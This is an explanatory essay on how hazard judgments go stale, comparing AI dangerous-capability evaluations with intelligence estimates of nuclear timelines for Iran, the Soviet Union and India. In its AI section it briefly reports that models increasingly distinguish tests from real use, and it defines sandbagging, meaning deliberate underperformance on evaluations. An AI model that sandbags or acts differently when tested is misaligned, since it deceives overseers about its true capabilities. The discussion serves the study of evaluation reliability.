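# Assessing fast-changing AI capabilities and slow-moving weapons programs

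## What is a hazard judgment, and how can it go stale?

A hazard judgment is a stated conclusion about whether, as of a given date, an actor or an AI system can cause a specified serious harm. Governments have made such judgments about rival weapons programs since the Second World War. AI companies and public institutes now make them about AI models, often shortly before release.

An intelligence agency might conclude that a state such as Iran is about a year from a nuclear weapon. An AI company might test its newest model and conclude that the model does not give serious help to an attacker. Both are hazard judgments. A government must act on the first by choosing between talks, sanctions and air strikes, and an executive must act on the second by deciding whether to put the model on sale. The shelf life of a hazard judgment is how long it remains true enough to act on.

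Analysts usually count a time-to-weapon estimate from a decision to build, so "about a year" means a year after that decision, not a year from now. If the leaders never decide to build and the facilities stay as they are, the same estimate can hold for a decade. The conclusion about the AI model includes no length of time, and people outside the company may begin to adapt the model on the day of release.

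### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines most of the AI vocabulary. A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs. Most current models learn from data and store what they have learned in their weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. A release makes a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own products. If the model is "open-weight", the public can download its weights.

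A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights. Several checkpoints can share a product name, so the name alone does not identify which one someone tested.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data or tasks. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. For example, a scaffold can give a model access to a calculator program, which improves its arithmetic. Inference-time compute is the computing used while a model works on a task, rather than during training. More of it lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. All three can improve a system's performance, but only fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

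A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful thing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists capabilities these tests may cover, including cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). Some evaluations are sets of questions and some are hacking exercises. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with a model's help against people who have, for example, only the internet. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance during a test. Testers who build a scaffold, fine-tune the model for the task and allow many attempts do much more elicitation than those who type in each question once.

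A result is a negative finding if the test shows that the capability is absent or below a threshold, and a positive finding if it shows that the capability is present. Results often fall in between. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

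For weapons programs, the central term is the intelligence estimate, a formal judgment by intelligence agencies about something uncertain. The best-known form is the US National Intelligence Estimate, whose conclusions often include a time-to-weapon estimate.

### The parts of a hazard judgment

A complete hazard judgment has five parts: the thing judged, the actor who would use it, the threshold of harm, the evidence and the date. Published judgments often omit one or two of these, which causes problems later.

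When analysts judge the hazard posed by a state, they assess its weapons program, meaning the facilities, materials and people. When testers judge an AI hazard, they may be assessing one checkpoint, a product name that covers several, a model together with its scaffold, or "AI" in general. Judgments about these go out of date at different rates, so readers need to know which one the testers meant in order to tell how long the judgment will hold.

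The actor matters because a judgment such as "no serious help to an attacker" can be true of one attacker and false of another. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have set capability levels according to who is helped. One level, which OpenAI called "High" and Anthropic "CBRN-3" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), covers substantial help to novices, such as people with an undergraduate science background, in making or obtaining dangerous weapons. The next covers help to experts in developing novel threats. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a negative finding about misuse holds only if the testers are better than the attacker at finding dangerous uses. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but are much less sure about well-resourced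 states. If the concern is an AI system acting on its own, the actor is the system, which might use abilities that testing did not reveal.

In the weapons case, the state is both builder and user, so identifying the actor seems to take no extra work, but judging intent is hard. A researcher who compared Cold War intelligence services writes on Good Authority, a political science site, that knowing a country's technologies and materials is enough to estimate its ability to build a weapon, but its leaders may not know themselves whether they want one, or how soon.

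Thresholds of harm are clearer for nuclear weapons than for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its strategic standing, while the usefulness of AI increases by degrees. Anyone who writes an AI threshold must therefore choose a point along a continuum. A list from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) includes the ability to "dramatically uplift" the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state program. This threshold specifies an actor and a kind of harm, which many do not, but two testers could still disagree about what "dramatically" means. A threshold also has to describe the harm itself rather than an impressive task that is only a step towards it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives the example of sophisticated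 laboratory guidance, which does not replace the biological materials and physical experiments needed to make a pathogen.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which can be physically demonstrated, with claims about AI, which outsiders find hard to substantiate, partly because AI is software and partly because some past claims hid the human labor behind it. When a model completes a task in an evaluation, that success sets a lower bound on its capabilities, but failures are harder to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Luca Righetti for the view that a model that fails a dangerous capability evaluation is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is far from helping a non-expert build a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart deny that failure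 is strong evidence of anything, because there is no principled way to check that the testers got the best performance out of the model.

The two positions are closer than they look. Righetti's inference works when the test is easier than the real harm and the testers try as hard as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers currently try that hard, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

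The remaining element is the date, which the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) handles well. This report from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, gives 14 March 2026 as the cut-off for its information and the following year as its main focus, so a reader knows how old the evidence is and how far ahead the agencies meant to look. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes something comparable for AI, with a record of versions and a list of triggers, such as a change to the model, that would require testers to reconsider the evaluation.

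Why the date carries so much weight can be put in symbols. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, write about organizations that deploy AI of any kind, but their scheme fits hazard judgments too. Let Conf stand for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence warrants a decision, and let τ be the confidence that the decision requires. A company may act while Conf exceeds τ. Unless someone renews the evidence, Conf falls, even if the system stays exactly as it was, because the users and the tools around it change. As a stylized form they offer

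Conf(t) = Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the date of the judgment and λ the rate of decay. Setting this equal to τ and solving for the elapsed time gives the shelf life, (1/λ) · ln(Conf₀/τ). Take invented numbers: a starting confidence of 0.95 and a requirement of 0.80. If λ is 5 percent a year, the judgment lasts about three and a half years. At 5 percent a month it lasts about three and a half months. A stricter requirement shortens both.

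Srivastava and Sah call the smooth curve illustrative and note that real decay often comes in jumps. They assert that evidence that would last years in traditional fields may last months or weeks in AI, but they have not measured this.

### Wrong, overtaken, or out of reach

When a hazard judgment fails, people tend to say that it "went out of date". Often it did nothing of the kind.

Some hazard judgments are wrong when they are made. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common flaw in how programs handle memory. Another team then gave the same model a better software scaffold, Project Naptime, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5 percent figure still correctly describes the model in the original test set-up, but as an estimate of what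 a skilled attacker could get out of the model, it was wrong on the day it appeared, provided that such an attacker could have built a similar scaffold. Models can also cause this kind of error. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and they define "sandbagging" as performing worse on an evaluation than the model can.

Other judgments are right when made but later become outdated, for example because a state without an enrichment plant builds one, or because somebody invents a technique that nobody had at the time of testing. If the actor could already have obtained the means to exceed the judgment on the date it was made, the judgment was wrong, and testing more often with the same weak methods will produce more wrong judgments. If those means became available only later, the methods were sound and the testers need to retest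 sooner. The two cases can look identical afterward. *The Singapore Consensus* observes that unexpected capabilities often come to light after deployment, and some of those capabilities were surely present from the start.

Some hazard judgments cannot be updated because the assessors have lost access. If a government expels inspectors, their last report may still be accurate, but no one outside can tell, and confidence in it gradually declines with no event to mark the change. AI evaluators face a milder version of this problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes outside testers who have so little time with a model that their elicitation stays shallow. The developer may also change the model significantly in the 20 business days before release, and testers whose access has ended cannot check the released version. Better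 methods and a stricter timetable don't help until the developer restores access. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone with the hardware can keep testing them.

### One model, or the best available

The claims "This model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" and "AI cannot help a novice make a pathogen" sound alike but become outdated for different reasons.

A hazard judgment about one fixed model fails when someone gets more capability from the same weights, for instance through a new scaffold or fine-tuning. It can also fail when the weights reach an actor the judgment did not consider. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers sometimes rely on advantages an attacker lacks, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to fine-tune. If the weights are stolen, testers immediately lose that advantage over the attacker, even though the model has not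 changed.

A hazard judgment about AI in general goes out of date as soon as any developer produces a more capable system. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives an example. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, a leading system in August 2024, as "Low" risk in the cyber, biological and loss-of-control domains. Within about seven months, it rated a newer system, Deep Research, "Medium" in all three. GPT-4o's own rating may still have been accurate, but a policymaker who had read "Low" as a statement about AI in general was out of date.

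A judgment about next year's best AI is a forecast and is even harder to make. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart object that the two could arrive together. Weapons estimates are more like judgments about the best available AI than about one model, because analysts follow a program that its owners keep working on.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

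The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has prominent backers. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) note that Elon Musk has called AI the greater risk, that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a regulator like the one for American nuclear plants. In September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists called for the AI industry to slow down. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz, describes their call as a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, covering early development, security strategy, international institutions and domestic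 safety rules.

Weapons intelligence is a narrower precedent than any of these. Like AI assessment, it requires someone to judge a harm that has not yet happened, early enough for the judgment to be useful. The same agencies increasingly do both. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), American developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release under a voluntary partnership. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reports that the House intelligence committee has warned that a failure of imagination about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven the incautious development of the bomb. It therefore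 recommends serious intelligence work on Chinese AI, including estimates of data centers' energy use.

The nuclear precedent fits AI best in the years from 1938, when scientists discovered fission, to 1945. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that the weapon worked, and analysts had only to judge who would get it and when. Several writers in Hatz's review note that no such agreement exists about the risks of AI, so an AI tester must often judge whether the harm is possible at all. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), altogether rejects ranking AI with nuclear weapons and holds that US intelligence agencies see AI as magnifying threats that already exist.

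Some critics in Hatz's review say that AI develops too fast and too unpredictably for nuclear models of governance, and that institutions cannot keep up. Klyman and Piliero argue that observers can notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, whereas an openly released model spreads at once and users can cheaply strip its guardrails by fine-tuning. AI Frontiers adds that better algorithms can improve performance without more chips, so no input constrains AI the way plutonium and enriched uranium constrain a bomb program. Hatz, who defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, concedes that the most relevant nuclear analogy may shift faster than researchers can study it. Yet Klyman and Piliero's own table of similarities and differences lists rapid evolution as something nuclear weapons and AI have in common.

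## Why can physical weapons programs be timed?

Analysts can estimate when a nuclear weapons program will produce a bomb because one step usually limits the pace of the whole program. They identify that step, work out how much of it remains, divide by the state's rate of progress, and add the time needed for later steps. The slowest step is usually producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Governments watch this step closely because it is, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) puts it, "the long pole in the tent". Analysts who misjudge the slowest step also get the date wrong, as American officials did in the 1940s when they underestimated the Soviet supply of uranium ore.

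### From a bottleneck to a date

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. In its simplest form it is a division:

T = (M − S) / R,

where M is the material that one weapon needs, S the amount already in stock and R the rate of production. For M, analysts often take 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a yardstick of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog. According to Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), a state that has never built a bomb would probably need that much or more, since it would waste some in manufacture. Suppose a plant could turn out 2 kilograms a month. A state with no stock would need twelve and a half months, while a state whose stock already amounted to 20 of the 25 kilograms would need two and a half. The plant is the same in both cases, so anyone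 who watched only the plant would miss the difference.

Real estimates are messier. Partly enriched uranium needs less further work, so S depends on each batch's enrichment level as well as its weight. R depends on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) the state has, how well they run and how many break. International Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) describes breakout time as "estimated rather than calculated" and reports that experts using the same numbers reached different answers, as did the governments then negotiating with Iran. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States reportedly ran a set of Iran's first-generation centrifuges to check its assumptions. The newer models have no comparable public record, so estimates that include them are less precise.

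At the end of the breakout period, the state has weapons-grade uranium but still has to build a bomb. International Crisis Group allowed a further 6 to 18 months for Iran to make a device and fit it to a missile. The total time is the sum of the two periods if the state finishes enriching the uranium before starting this work, but roughly the longer of the two if it does both at once.

Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon depend heavily on whether the steps happen at the same time or one after the other. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment to keep breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, at a year or more. When the deal was finished, US intelligence agencies estimated that the remaining work on a device would also take about a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*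 (2026) recounts that the agencies assumed Iran would do both at once, and so estimated about a year in total. If Iran did one after the other, the same figures would give about two years.

The usual estimate also covers only a single, untested device. If Iran wanted to test one bomb and keep another, it would need twice the material, and International Crisis Group estimates that a small arsenal would take several times as long. A government might well decide that one untested bomb isn't worth the sanctions or air strikes that rushing to build it could bring, so breakout time is the minimum for a result the state may not want.

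### Why the clock runs slowly

In May 2019, a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. Breakout time was then about twelve months. By June 2020, estimates ranged from three to six months. This was a steep fall for a weapons program, but it took more than a year because Iran had to install more centrifuges and wait for them to enrich uranium. The number of first-generation centrifuges in use rose from the 5,060 the deal allowed to more than 6,100, and the stock of low-enriched uranium passed a metric ton. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance and the agency reported on them, so an analyst who had written "twelve months" in early 2019 had plenty of warning that the figure needed revising.

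Analysts get this warning partly because fissile material is hard to make discreetly. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel) give off detectable emissions or require large installations. Building the weapon itself can take place in small laboratories, where outsiders have little hope of seeing it. Governments and inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material, which is both the bottleneck and the easiest part to observe. (The closest counterparts in AI are chips and electric power.)

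In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, described a new underground site in Iran that it had found in satellite images. It called the speed of construction unusual, but the work still unfolded over several months. The first signs dated from mid-December 2025, a road towards the tunnels appeared in January 2026, and a second tunnel began to emerge only in June. The institute said the site's function was unclear and would not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to Report's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026).

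Large plants have also escaped notice. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret program until 1991, and Iran secretly built its two main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies had exposed them. US agencies long judged that if Iran tried to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities than the ones inspectors visited. Yet the one-year breakout figure covered only declared facilities, the route the agencies thought less likely. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was because the figure was a proxy that helped negotiators decide how many centrifuges and how much uranium to allow. It served that purpose well enough, but it was never a full measure of how soon Iran could have a weapon.

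Allison and Herzog think that secret programs may become harder to detect. They compare P, an index of how well a state can conceal a program, with D, an index of how well others can detect one. They start P at 20 and D at 50, a lead of 30 for the detectors. P then rises along a smooth S-curve as commercial AI and manufacturing tools improve, whereas D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis such as the discovery in Iraq. The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog offer the model to structure the problem, not as a forecast. By their reasoning, detection is the part of the slow clock that could change soonest. Analysts would lose their warning if they could no longer see a plant being built, even if construction took as long as ever.

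### Iran, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day campaign, and in late February 2026 they went to war with Iran again. In May 2026 Reuters reported US intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon, in a story Ynetnews ran as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Before June 2025 the agencies thought Iran could probably produce the uranium and build a bomb in around three to six months. After the June 2025 strikes they raised their estimate to about nine months to a year. It had not changed by May 2026, after two months of the new war.

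These figures come from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, two for the figure before the strikes and three for the later ones. The agencies have not published the figures, and the Congressional Research Service describes the current timeline as unclear in an update dated 13 October 2026. Outside government, the Arms Control Association gave some support to the earlier figure, judging that before June 2025 Iran could have made enough material for several bombs within a week and warheads "likely within six months". All of these times start from a decision to build, which US agencies did not believe Iran had made.

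The longer record, which mixes official, leaked and outside estimates, shows how differently the two clocks can behave.

| Date | Enough material for one weapon | A complete weapon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | — | Arms Control Association |
| 2015 deal in force | about 1 year | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | about 2 years (leaked Israeli assessment) | Arms Control Association |
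| Spring 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| Shortly before June 2025 | probably under 1 week | 3–6 months | Congressional Research Service; Ynetnews |
| After June 2025, and in May 2026 | — | 9 months to 1 year | Ynetnews |

Between the deal and the spring of 2022, Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to make the material for a weapon, fell roughly fiftyfold, from a year to a week. The total time to make a weapon hardly changed, because the work on the device still took about a year and had become the bottleneck. Both measures were needed to judge the danger, since breakout time alone exaggerated how fast it was growing, and the total didn't show that Iran had nearly finished the part of the work that outsiders could see and interrupt.

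Two months of war in 2026 left the estimate unchanged, which the sources attributed partly to the choice of targets. Israel hit some nuclear sites, but US attacks concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry. Some analysts added that after June 2025 there were few major nuclear targets left that could be destroyed easily and safely. The main reason, however, is Iran's enriched uranium. Before the June 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. The agency and Western governments believe most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of the program, told Reuters the material was probably in deep underground sites that American munitions cannot reach.

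The June 2025 strikes cut R, the rate of production, by wrecking the three enrichment plants known to be running, but left S, the stock, largely unchanged. Uranium at 60 percent needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade, so the stock in those tunnels represents years of enrichment already done. Further bombing of missile factories and barracks changes neither R nor S. The Reuters report therefore concludes that a significantly longer timeline may require destroying or removing the stock.

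Even that would not force Iran to start over. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), Iran very likely has uranium enriched to lower levels stored at several sites, and probably some surviving centrifuges. Starting from that uranium would take longer, though the association says it is hard to tell how much longer.

The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. Israel has killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector who runs the institute that found the new underground site, told Reuters that the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran is now less able to protect a rush to build a weapon because its air defenses are damaged. An estimate of how long the work takes doesn't account for whether others could stop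 Iran in time.

### When the inspectors leave

The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, it said it was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

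Five days later the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported him as saying that the agency had received no data on Iran's declared material and facilities apart from the Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany then quoted the agency's finding that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, they added that inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that lets an inspector confirm that today's canisters are the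 ones counted last time.

The agency has not found that Iran moved the uranium or enriched it further, but it has lost the means to tell whether Iran did either. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, a Gulf News analysis of 16 November, notes that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap to advance towards a bomb.

This uncertainty widens the range of the time-to-weapon estimate without shifting it up or down. The 440-kilogram count dates from June 2025. The number of centrifuges is even less certain, because the agency lost track of their production in 2021 and Iran could have made more than inspectors saw installed. If the uranium is under rubble and the unvisited plant is empty, nine months to a year may be too short. If Iran moved some of the uranium before the strikes and has a working plant that nobody has seen, the true time could be much closer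 to the old estimate of three to six months. The Arms Control Association thinks Iran could have moved some of the uranium. The canisters are about the size of a scuba tank, Iran had told the agency that it would take special measures to protect its material if attacked, and eight days passed between Israel's first strikes and the American strike on Fordow.

Before June 2025, this judgment went out of date slowly, and inspectors kept updating it. The starting date in Srivastava and Sah's decay formula now stays at June 2025, however slowly the program is moving.

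Other sources fill part of the gap. US intelligence officials told the *New York Times* in March 2026 that Iran could reach the Isfahan uranium through a small opening, and one of them suggested that the United States and Israel were watching the site and would very probably notice any attempt to move the uranium. The same month, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June strikes, according to Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the sites the two campaigns had damaged. These findings are useful for large, known sites, but they are much weaker evidence about a few canisters in a place nobody has thought to watch.

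Inspectors seem unlikely to regain access soon. Iran says it will keep them out of the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and its other conditions are met. On 29 November 2026, the head of its atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, added that the IAEA could not demand access unless it first condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*.

### What moves fast in a slow program

The decision to build a weapon has no construction time. In 2025 US agencies judged that Iran was not building a bomb, partly because the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. The first strikes of the 2026 war killed him, which removed that basis for the judgment even though the uranium and the tunnels were the same the next morning. Iran's government has since said that it has no intention of developing nuclear weapons, and it repeated the commitment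 in a memorandum with the United States in June 2026. In November a former adviser to the supreme leader said that Iran might enrich to 90 percent, supposedly for propulsion. Stephen N R rightly declines to treat this statement as an official decision.

A state that could build a weapon quickly will not necessarily decide to build one sooner. When International Crisis Group wrote in 2015, Iran's breakout time had been under six months for about four years, and Iran had not tried to build a weapon. Leaders can also change their method quickly. Allison and Herzog use political scientist Vipin Narang's scheme, in which a state may hedge (build up the capability under cover of a civilian program), hide or sprint. A state that is hiding may start to sprint if it fears exposure, and an estimate that assumed a cautious pace would then be too long.

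A stockpile lets a state use in days material that took years to accumulate. Iran's breakout time could therefore shrink from a year to a week even though no centrifuge had become fifty times faster. Experience also accumulates, and it is harder to give up than uranium, which Iran could have shipped abroad. US officials thought that if Iran had gone back to the limits of the 2015 deal, its breakout time would still have been less than the original year, because its engineers had learned to run better machines.

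Foreign help can let a state skip steps that analysts expected it to work through alone. The best-known supplier was the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to other governments, including Libya's. An estimate based on a country's own industry would have missed such a purchase until someone discovered the trade. Iran could one day be the source of such help. The Arms Control Association warns that if Iran's government collapsed, thieves might take nuclear material and scientists might sell their expertise, though in March 2026 it considered the risk of a black market low.

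Military strikes are the one fast element that usually lengthens the timeline. Twelve days of bombing in Iran in June 2025 added about half a year, if Reuters' sources are right. CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported in November 2026 that forces already in the region could begin another offensive within two to four days of an order. Strikes may also hasten the decision to build a weapon, since they give a government a new reason to want a deterrent.

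In 2015, the International Crisis Group argued that it made little practical difference whether breakout took 6, 12 or 24 months, because bombers could arrive within days of an alarm. This argument depended on inspectors being there to raise the alarm.

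## How accurate were intelligence estimates of weapons timelines?

From 1960 onward, American analysts were usually right about which states would seek nuclear weapons. They were much less reliable about when a state would have them. They expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came, and neither they nor their British colleagues warned of India's first test. In 2017 they reportedly told a new president that he had years to stop North Korea from developing a missile, which it tested within months. They also estimated the pace of an Iraqi program that no longer existed. Scholars who have assessed the wider record disagree about whether the agencies more often overstated or understated the danger, largely because they counted different things.

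### The Soviet bomb, 1946 to 1949

In October 1946, the Office of Reports and Estimates, which moved from the CIA's forerunner to the CIA in 1947, made the first American judgment on a Soviet bomb. It gave the subject one paragraph in a paper on several kinds of weapon, and its analysts called any estimate so far ahead "at best educated guesswork". *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the dates that the office gave over the next three years.

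| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | — |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 ("almost certain") | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. In Steury's words, the projections had become "more precise but less accurate". The 1946 range began only four months after the actual test date, but further analysis led the office to put more and more weight on the later end of that range. In July 1948 its analysts thought the test was probably five years away, but it was less than fourteen months away.

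Analysts didn't learn of the test at once. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on it, notes that they repeated the "mid-1953" estimate in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. An Air Force plane had by then picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, many of them from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible, so they turned to uranium ore, which they believed they could measure. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. The American and British governments had also taken control of foreign sources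 and restricted exports of equipment. In June 1947, the analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

The analysts used the American timetable to turn their information about ore into a date. They judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one American scientists first ran in December 1942. The Manhattan Project carried out its first test two years and seven months later, in July 1945. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts gave as the "absolute lower limit".

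Steury thinks the American timetable was a poor guide because it took no account of what the Soviets had learned from spies, from captured German scientists, from the official American history of the project, or simply from knowing that a bomb could work. Yet the date it produced was wrong by only four months. More of the error came from the analysts' expectation that ore shortages would hold the Soviets well below the American pace, which pushed the probable date out to 1953.

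They had good evidence against the ore figures. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I.G. Farben works near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use very pure calcium to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. Later in 1947 a source at the plant supplied manifests for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team was producing uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the works matched the production figures.

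The analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviets would have used up the 514 tons of oxide in less than nine months. Either the calcium had some other explanation or the Soviets had far more ore than the surveys showed. In their June 1947 report, the analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors but dismissed them because the known ore couldn't supply them. But the Soviets had been mining deposits in the Ural Mountains since 1946, and no Western analyst had direct evidence that these deposits existed.

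A year later the office revised the ore figures. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, the agency's director reported that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The analysts therefore raised the number of bombs they expected. They now allowed for up to 20 by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or up to 50 if it came in 1950. They did not change their estimate of when the first bomb would come, although they had attributed its delay to a shortage of ore.

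Explanations of the failure differ but are compatible. Henry Lowenhaupt, then a CIA scientist, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have distrusted reports from secret sources, and notes that none of the office's roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that the United States centralized its nuclear intelligence against Germany but not against the Soviet Union. Espionage explains only part of the error, since Burr estimates that it saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, still about two years or more before the "most probable" date.

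In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency's estimate of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb had been off by only "a few months". He could say this because the agency had always given an early date as well as a probable one. The committee's chairman then read out the probable date, mid-1953. Other predictions were further off. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and Truman thought they would "never" build a bomb. British analysts, who also based their estimate on uranium ore, came closer than the CIA's probable date, estimating January 1951.

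### India and the promise of warning

In July 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, judged that India could test a plutonium device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. By October it was giving the same interval for "a nuclear weapon", which is harder to make than a test device. Bollfrass scores this as an overestimate in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares declassified American, British and West German assessments.

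India's later work provides a rough check on the estimates. Its scientists formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972, with several more years of theoretical work behind them than in 1965, and exploded one in May 1974, about two years later. India probably could not deliver a weapon until about 1990. The Americans were even more optimistic about Indian engineering. In October 1964 they thought India could have about a dozen bombs by 1970, and in 1966 they wrote that it could test a device within a year of deciding to do so.

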